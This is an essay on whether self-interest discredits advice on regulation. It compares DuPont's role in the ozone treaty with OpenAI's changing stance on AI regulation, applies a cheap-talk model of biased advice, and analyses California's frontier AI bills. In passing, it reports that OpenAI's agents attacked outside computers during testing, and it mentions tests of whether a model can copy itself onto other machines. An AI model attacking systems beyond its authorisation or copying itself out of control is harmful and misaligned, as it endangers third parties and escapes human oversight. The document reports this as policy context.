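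Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly, beginning in London in 1990, when they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full assessment is due at the end of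 the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Researchers now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2026 hole is large mostly because the polar vortex, a ring of winds around Antarctica, was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

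A gap in the treaty is also slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Governments exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

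### Mill and Scanlon on motive

If the treaty was good for the world, DuPont's reasons for supporting it may not matter. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this view in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that a person's motive matters a great deal to their worth, but not to whether their action is right. Someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. By this argument, DuPont was right to support the treaty even if it was thinking only about the price of refrigerants.

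The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote to a later edition that the tyrant's act differs from an ordinary rescuer's, because the rescue is only the first step of a worse act. Mill defines intention as what a person wills to do, and says that the morality of an act depends entirely on it. He defines motive as the feeling that makes the person will it, and says that motive has no bearing on the act's morality "when it makes no difference in the act".

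To apply this to DuPont, we have to decide what it was trying to do. If it intended to reduce CFCs worldwide, its hope of selling substitutes was a motive, like the rescuer's hope of payment. If it intended a weak treaty that would prevent a strong American law, it was doing something less admirable. The evidence is mixed. DuPont's scientists had advised a worldwide cap because they thought growth in CFCs was dangerous. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that its officials preferred a watered-down treaty to stricter domestic rules, and wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA was asking for ten.

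The philosopher T. M. Scanlon goes further than Mill, arguing in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that even intentions don't usually decide whether an act is permissible. Permissibility depends on the reasons for and against the act, including its likely effects on other people. The agent's own reasons affect the act's meaning, which is its significance for the people involved. For example, suppose a nephew visits his aunt in hospital only because he hopes to inherit her house. He is still allowed to visit, but if she found out why he came, she would have reason to see their relationship differently.

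Environmentalists could similarly welcome DuPont's announcement without thinking better of DuPont. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect whether an act is permissible. They can help us predict what someone will do next, and therefore what effects the act will have. They can also matter when someone gains others' cooperation by misleading them about his intentions. DuPont's promise in the 1970s might be an example. Smith argues that it gave the company credibility and stalled the move towards a ban. If executives never meant to keep it, they wronged the legislators who relied on it, whatever later happened to the ozone layer. Smith shows that DuPont was slow to keep the promise,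 since it was still making CFCs in 1995, though the company said the US government had asked it to continue. Her evidence better supports the claim that DuPont was unreliable than the claim that it lied.

### DuPont's substitutes as a test

Mill's argument applies only when the motive makes no difference to the act, and a company's motive often does. A company that wants to sell new chemicals will favour a rule that replaces one chemical with another over a rule that removes the need for any. It will want enough time to build its factories, and lenient treatment for its own substitutes. It may stop supporting the policy once it has nothing more to gain. Mill allows for this, because he says a motive can reveal a disposition likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. On this view, DuPont's motive is a reason to distrust its advice about what should come after a limit on CFCs, but not to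 reject the limit itself.

The replacements for CFCs were mostly two families of compounds. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont told Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could do every job in the near term. It added that the mere possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes.

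DuPont had a reasonable case for HCFCs. One of them, HCFC-123, had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of a common CFC, and without such compounds many customers might have kept using CFCs longer. Congress could have checked both points without knowing why DuPont raised them. But customers did not always need DuPont's chemicals. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress limited HCFCs in 1990 despite DuPont's objections, and governments later phased them out under the treaty.

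DuPont's advice on how fast to phase out CFCs also followed its interests. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry's past warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it moved up its own deadline to 1996, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). New measurements had shown ozone disappearing faster than expected, which was a good reason to hurry, but DuPont was also further along with its substitutes by then. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable that year. Smith dates the company's campaign for faster cuts to 1986–1988, but the hearing she quotes took place in 1990, and Heckert's letter shows that DuPont was still resisting drastic cuts in March 1988.

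DuPont supported a phase-out of HFCs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. This is harder to predict from the profit motive, because DuPont had spent more than $500 million developing alternatives to CFCs and had opened the world's largest factory for one of the HFCs. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". A limit on supply raises the price of the old product and creates demand for the new one. The profit motive does predict DuPont's support, but only for someone who knows that the company had newer refrigerants to sell. Anyone could learn that from its product line without judging its sincerity.

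In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 percent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The choice of HFCs was therefore harmful, and governments are still correcting it, but the move away from CFCs also greatly reduced global warming, as the International Ozone Commission noted in *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

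DuPont's interests affected which remedies it recommended and how fast it wanted to move. They had less effect on the outcome, because governments could revise the treaty when new evidence arrived and did not have to take DuPont's word about substitutes. DuPont also gained less from the treaty than it had hoped, because customers found ways to do without its products and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs in 1990.

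Self-interest can support good policy and sometimes makes it more durable. Once DuPont had built factories for CFC substitutes, it wanted other companies to stop selling CFCs, and would have wanted this even if its managers had stopped caring about the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to find and recruit companies that stand to gain from a rule, much as bootleggers and Baptists end up on the same side. They doubted this would work as well for climate change, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall heavily on particular industries. CFCs brought in 2 percent of DuPont's sales and the company could offer customers a substitute, which a coal company cannot do with coal.

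## OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 and its later positions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed its position on regulation twice in a little over three years, whereas DuPont took 14 years to go from opposing limits on CFCs to promising to stop making them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. By the spring of 2025 the company wanted relief from state laws, and Altman was telling senators that a heavy-handed government approval process for AI would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

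Some of the contradictions in this record, which critics see as hypocritical, are smaller than they look because the proposals differed in what they required and who would have paid.

### A licence for the most powerful models

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of AI. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke their licences. When Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write, Altman added audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers. He was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider either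 licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold.

A developer of small models would have paid nothing, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and anyone trying to catch up with them would have needed a licence. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and many people considered it the best model available. The company could have paid for an application out of its existing business, while a newcomer would have needed a licence before selling a comparable product. Licensing could therefore have raised rivals' costs. But the agency could also have stopped OpenAI from selling its best model, and Altman did not ask for an exemption for models already on the market, like the one that protected Marlboro. He also told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which removes one personal motive but not the company's interest.

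The request was also easy to make. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the same hearing.

### Lobbying on Europe's AI Act

Five weeks later, in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Billy Perrigo (2023) published documents that seemed to show another side of the company. The European Union was writing its AI Act, which puts strict duties such as transparency and human oversight on "high risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI had argued in a seven-page paper sent to European officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

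Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, not on the builder of the general model. For example, if a small firm used GPT-3 to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the small firm would bear the cost of compliance. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, because it thought a duty to label such content was enough. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and for freedom to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment.

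The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment and contained an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Much larger companies were lobbying in the same direction, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced the result.

Perrigo contrasts the lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is real, but OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT. Someone could consistently think that GPT-3 needed little regulation and that much more capable models would need a licence. The timing is a weaker defence of Altman's statement in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

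Daniel Leufer of the advocacy group Access Now said that OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum. A licence for future models would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, whereas the European rules would have applied to products it was already selling. Both a company that worries only about future models and one that wants to look responsible with little effort would support the licence and resist the European rules.

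### Relief from state laws and from prior approval

In March 2025, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. He suggested that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In exchange, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Participating companies would be protected from liability, and federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI had opposed. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

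This plan would have placed almost no burden on AI companies. It would have left the people whom the state laws were meant to protect worse off, with a voluntary programme in place of those laws.

Lehane's main argument was competition with China, and Fortune (2025) remarked on how often he invoked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a model Lehane rated as no better than several American ones. He still took R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrowing, and argued that state laws would narrow it further because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

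The request had defenders outside the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) treated it as raising serious questions about national security and the division of power between Washington and the states. There is a good case for one national rule, especially for companies too small to employ lawyers in every state. But that case supports replacing state laws with a federal one, and in 2025 OpenAI proposed no mandatory federal rules to replace them.

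Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. His written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) reported that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. The testimony contained no request for licences. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was now in power.

In the transcript published by Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), Altman used the word "disastrous" in reply to Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Few witnesses would have endorsed something described that way. Senator Brian Schatz then said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no and that some policy was good,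 but he had become more afraid of it going too far as he learned "more about how the world works".

Cruz's wording only partly explains the change. Altman had proposed a narrower approval process two years earlier, for only the most powerful models, but he did not tell Cruz that it might still be worth having. He was also asked about a modest proposal, whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, and replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The three other executives on the panel all said yes.

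Altman complained that a long process before release made European users wait for new products. A wait of a few months mattered much more to OpenAI now that it had half a billion weekly users than it would have in 2023, when, as Altman recalled, its product was still "a curiosity".

### The return to mandatory rules

OpenAI gradually moved back towards supporting regulation. In February 2026, Lehane's *AI raises the stakes for national security* described new laws in California and New York as landmark safety legislation. By May, with federal legislation stalled, he was lobbying for similar laws state by state, a strategy he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois approach, which requires outside audits of AI developers. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, even the critic Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised.

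The new strategy served some of the same goals as the old one. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published in July, Lehane still warned against a patchwork of state laws, and he wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI had published a proposal for a federal law in June. A clause-by-clause analysis in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal explained how it would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk or who should assess it.

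Lehane made OpenAI's strongest request on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that AI systems that speed up AI research require "more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reporting. The rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt startups. This partly answers the charge that OpenAI wants to shut out competitors, but a startup would still face the rules once it got close to the frontier.

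He said the matter was urgent because of OpenAI's progress. Its newest model, Astra, was much more capable, and its agents could do some research tasks that take skilled researchers several days. State law had also changed since March 2025, when most of the rules that worried OpenAI were only bills. By September 2026 three large states had acted on frontier safety, so a federal law might replace requirements that the company would otherwise have to meet.

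Lehane also endorsed four California bills, whose costs would fall on different people:

| Bill | What it would do | Who would mainly bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The state and the organisations that apply |
| AB 1405 | Make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence | Auditors |
| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Companies that make DNA or the equipment for it |
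| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, potentially including OpenAI |

OpenAI risked little by supporting the first three. It would have more to lose from another rule Lehane supported, which would require companies to promptly notify anyone whose security their models breached during testing. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that July.

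Even in September, the company had not fully returned to its 2023 position. Altman had then described an agency that could revoke licences. The Institute for Security and Technology analyst points out that under OpenAI's June proposal, which Lehane again recommended, the government's evaluator cannot block a model's release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release. Lehane did write that governments should set safety standards for when development must slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them.

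### What inconsistency proves

If licensing was necessary in 2023 and prior approval would have been disastrous in 2025, something changed in between. Otherwise, at least one of Altman's statements was wrong. We can't tell from the contradiction which explanation is correct. A supporter of licensing can quote his 2023 statement and an opponent can quote his 2025 one, but neither learns anything about licensing by doing so. Similarly, a parent who smokes may still be right to tell a child not to.

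Someone who changes his mind is inconsistent, but he is a hypocrite only if he professed a standard he didn't accept for himself. To show that Altman was a hypocrite in 2023, a critic would need evidence that he didn't want the licensing agency when he asked for it. The European documents are suggestive, but they concern a different law and an earlier model.

Inconsistency matters more when we have to take someone's word. In 2025 Altman assured the senators that the industry was moving quickly towards the right safety standards and needed room to do so. The senators had no good way to check this. Sixteen months later Lehane wrote that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough. A senator who had relied on Altman's assurance would have reason to give the next one less weight.

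The changes have several innocent explanations, and we can compare each with the record. OpenAI itself offers one, which is new evidence. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that the company now supported some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". People should change their minds when they learn more, and in this case the company's change was consistent with the evidence.

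New evidence explains the change of 2025 less well. In written testimony that year, Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that works at a human level in many fields, during President Trump's time in office. If he believed this, he must have thought the systems that worried him in 2023 were now closer. DeepSeek's progress was new evidence that regulation might have serious drawbacks, but it was hardly evidence that AI was safer. The jump of 2026 is also harder to present as a surprise, because OpenAI had told Congress to expect something bigger by January 2029.

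Another explanation, which is partly right, is that OpenAI was judging different bills. Supporting a federal licence for a few companies does not commit anyone to supporting 781 state bills, many of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's preferences have also been fairly stable. Altman asked for independent audits in 2023, and the company supported them in Illinois in 2026. It has long preferred national rules to state ones. But the differences between the bills do not explain why OpenAI changed its own proposal from a mandatory federal scheme to a voluntary one.

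The change in political conditions best fits the timing of OpenAI's shift. Fortune (2025) observed that lawmakers in 2023 had focused on safety and regulation, whereas the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". The policy analyst Peter Wildeford asked what had changed between 2023 and 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and fit in with the mood.

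This can be innocent too. An advocate who thinks licensing is the best policy may reasonably ask for something achievable instead when no one will vote for it. Saying that prior approval would be a disaster goes further than dropping the request. If Altman still privately wanted licences for the most powerful models, his answer to Cruz was misleading. If he had changed his mind, he owed the senators a better explanation than that he had learned how the world works.

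The political explanation also gives people less reason to rely on OpenAI's advice. If a company tells each committee roughly what it wants to hear, its statements mostly reflect the committee's views, and we can learn very little about AI from them. That would apply to the 2023 testimony too, including the parts that supporters of regulation liked.

### The economics of interested advice

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), is the standard economic analysis of how much a listener can learn from an adviser who has an interest in the decision. It covers what economists call "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in a proof and supplied a correct one, but the result stands.

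In a simple model, a senator chooses how strict AI regulation should be, from 0 (no rules) to 1 (the strictest possible). The right level depends on how dangerous AI is. An adviser from an AI company knows the right level, but the senator doesn't and thinks every level is equally likely to be right. She wants to choose the right level, and her loss is the square of her distance from it. The adviser's company would profit from rules slightly stricter than that, so he wants the right level plus some amount *b*, and his loss is the square of the distance from that higher level. Both of them know *b*, which measures their conflict of interest.

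Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the right level is 0.5. If the senator believes whatever number she hears, the adviser will say 0.6. She knows this and will subtract 0.1, so he will say 0.7, and so on. Precise numbers become useless, but the adviser can still credibly say "low" or "high".

The adviser and the senator can settle into a pattern in which he says "low" when the right level is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. When she hears "low", her best guess is 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, so she chooses that. When she hears "high", she chooses 0.65, the middle of the rest. If the right level is 0.2, the adviser would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". If the right level is 0.5, he would like 0.6 and truthfully says "high". The cutoff is 0.3 because at that level he would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. He has no reason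 to lie, although both of them know he is biased.

At any boundary *x* between two neighbouring ranges, the adviser must be indifferent, so *x* + *b* must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, the extra lengths add up to 4*b* × (0 + 1 + … + (*N* − 1)), which is 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The whole scale has length 1, so *N* ranges, and therefore *N* messages, are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

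At *b* = 0.1, two messages need 0.4 of the scale, which fits, but three need 1.2, which does not. At *b* = 0.25, even two messages would need the entire scale, leaving the lower range with no length. At that value of *b* or higher, the senator learns nothing and might as well choose 0.5 without asking.

| Conflict of interest, *b* | Most messages that can survive | Share of the senator's expected loss that the advice removes |
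|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96 percent |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81 percent |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63 percent |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27 percent |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

At *b* = 0.1, the senator can tell only "low" from "high", yet this removes well over half of her expected loss. Someone who ignored the adviser because of his conflict of interest would lose this benefit. At *b* = 0.2 he still sends two messages, but "low" now means below 0.1, so he says "high" nine times out of ten and she learns much less. We therefore need to know roughly how large an adviser's interest is compared with what he and the public both want, not just that he has one.

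These figures are the best the two can do. If the senator ignores everything the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to say anything useful, and that situation can also persist. Before the adviser learns the right level, both would be better off in the most informative pattern, so he too would gain from her listening.

When interests are completely opposed, so that whatever one side gains the other loses, cheap talk conveys nothing useful, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. OpenAI's interests partly overlap with the public's, because an AI catastrophe would be terrible for OpenAI too, and people who fear dangerous products will not buy them. Their interests diverge over delay, cost and rules that weaken OpenAI's competitors. A legislator can therefore give more weight to OpenAI's view that models are becoming dangerous than to its view on whether the government should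 be able to block a release.

The model assumes that the senator knows *b*, which limits its usefulness here because people disagree about even the direction of OpenAI's bias. The company was biased towards strictness in 2023 if licences would mainly have shut out its competitors, and towards laxity in 2025 if prior approval would mainly have delayed its own products. Its interests may have changed as its business grew, which would explain the change of position without any new evidence about AI.

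### Advice against the adviser's bias

In Crawford and Sobel's example, advice is more informative when it goes against the adviser's interest. When an adviser who wants stricter rules says "low" at *b* = 0.1, the listener can narrow the right level to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 when he says "high".

The political scientist Randall Calvert made a related argument in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) about why sensible leaders so often consult people who already share their views. He argued that when a leader has to choose between two options, a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because the adviser will recommend the option he dislikes only when the evidence for it is very strong.

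An adviser's financial interest can greatly affect how much his recommendation should count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a strict rule is needed. An adviser who would lose money from the rule recommends it 60 percent of the time when it is needed and 5 percent when it isn't. His recommendation should raise her estimate to about 84 percent. Another adviser, who would profit from the rule, recommends it 95 percent of the time when it is needed and 60 percent when it isn't. His recommendation should raise her estimate only to about 40 percent. If she will vote for the rule only when she thinks it is more likely than not to be needed, the second adviser's support alone would not be enough to change her vote.

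OpenAI's request for relief from state laws in March 2025 was weak evidence that the bills were bad, because any company facing 781 bills could be expected to make it. Its support for audits in Illinois was more informative, because audits cost it money and it had recently wanted a voluntary scheme. Calvin's praise is also somewhat informative, because a critic of OpenAI has no obvious reason to praise it.

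The call for mandatory rules in September 2026 is harder to assess. It went against the interest OpenAI had shown in 2025, but that interest may have changed by then. Six days earlier, Altman had confirmed that the government reviewed Astra before its release. The review was voluntary, he said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), "but we of course did it." A company that already submits to reviews loses little if they become compulsory, and it gains if less careful competitors have to submit as well. That may be a good reason to make reviews compulsory, but it makes OpenAI's support weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if the company were resisting reviews of its own models.

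A legislator could ask OpenAI whether it would now accept an evaluator with the power to block a release. Altman proposed an agency with comparable power in 2023, when OpenAI had far fewer customers waiting for its next model. Agreeing today could delay the company's own releases, so the legislator would learn more from a yes than from another call for national standards.

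## California's bills on frontier AI

Congress never voted on the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023, so nobody could check its clauses for favours to OpenAI. But in California, State Senator Scott Wiener got two bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) through both houses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Companies, investors and activists questioned each other's motives throughout, even though anyone could read the bills.

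### What the two bills contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's large model was covered only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

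The bill was narrower than news reports made it sound. The Attorney General could sue only over a breach of the bill's duties, and "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. Michigan Public (2024) had reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harms caused by AI models and required a "kill switch".

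This limit mattered to Meta, which let people download its Llama models, because Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. But it would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks, which is difficult when anyone can remove the safeguards. Meta had a commercial reason to dislike the bill, but its complaint about open models also had a basis in the bill's text.

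SB 53 requires much less. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

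| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Relief for small companies | None by company size, but cheaper models are exempt | Lighter duties if revenue is $500 million or less |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No comparable limit |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
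| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest fine on a developer | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The two thresholds would treat start-ups differently as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a company rents processors at $2 an hour, and each performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A training run just above 10^26 operations takes about 71 million processor hours and costs about $143 million, so both bills would cover it. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $71 million and only SB 53 would cover it.

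SB 53's lighter duties are weaker than they first appear, because the clause on fines names only the large developers, so a small company that failed to publish its report would not be fined under that clause. Even for the large developers, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost the developer of a $100 million model $10 million.

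### The reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

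Newsom described SB 1047 accurately. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold for computing power and a revenue test that is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. In SB 53's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Any objection to SB 1047 for using size to measure danger also applies to SB 53.

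The two bills differed far more in the burden they placed on developers than in their criteria for which developers to cover, so the burden probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. He may also have had more confidence in SB 53 because it drew on a report he had commissioned from academic experts after the veto.

A suspicious reader could explain Newsom's veto in other ways. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Newsom pointed out in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. These possible motives are a good reason to compare the two bills closely. The comparison shows a weakness in his stated argument, but not whether he was thinking about jobs, donors or good policy.

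### Interests on both sides

SB 1047 divided people who all had money at stake. Musk supported it and Representative Nancy Pelosi criticised it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Gluck counted OpenAI among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | What was at stake |
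|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Supported it | His company xAI would have had to comply, but so would OpenAI, which he was suing |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | It would have paid for audits, while rivals would have had to adopt practices it already followed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Delays and possible fines for its main products |
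| Google | Opposed it | Duties as a developer, and also as a cloud provider that would have had to check some customers |
| Meta | Opposed it | Responsibility for modified copies of models it gave away |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups | Opposed it | The value of their shares in AI companies |

Any of these positions is easy to explain by self-interest. Musk might have supported the bill to slow down OpenAI, and if he had opposed it, critics could have said that he was protecting xAI. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI that spring, so Musk and one of his investors took opposite sides on a bill that would have regulated a company they both partly owned.

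If a legislator ignores Anthropic's cautious support because Anthropic had something to gain, she must also ignore Andreessen Horowitz's opposition, since the firm had something to lose. Once she has done this for everyone, she has learned nothing about the bill from any of them. An argument from motive favours neither side when applied evenly, but people tend to use it only against the side they already disagree with.

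Some statements still deserve more weight than others, because advice that goes against the adviser's interest is more informative. Anthropic's support was therefore slightly more informative to legislators than OpenAI's opposition, since the bill would have cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic also stood to gain from the burden on its rivals.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and critics said he would profit if the law required audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Giving up the stake was some evidence of his sincerity, but it did not change the bill, so anyone who had thought the audits too expensive still had the same reason to think so.

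The sides differed somewhat on SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists only one frontier developer, Anthropic, among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by joining similar federal or European schemes.

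### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature and admitted that he was afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

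Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei argued in a statement that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He added that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Amodei's remark about his customers is also an argument from motive, and it isn't much better than Sacks's. A company can want most start-ups to succeed and still hope to hold back the few that compete with it. The remark about the exemption is more useful because we can check it. It is nearly right, though small developers of frontier models have the few duties described above.

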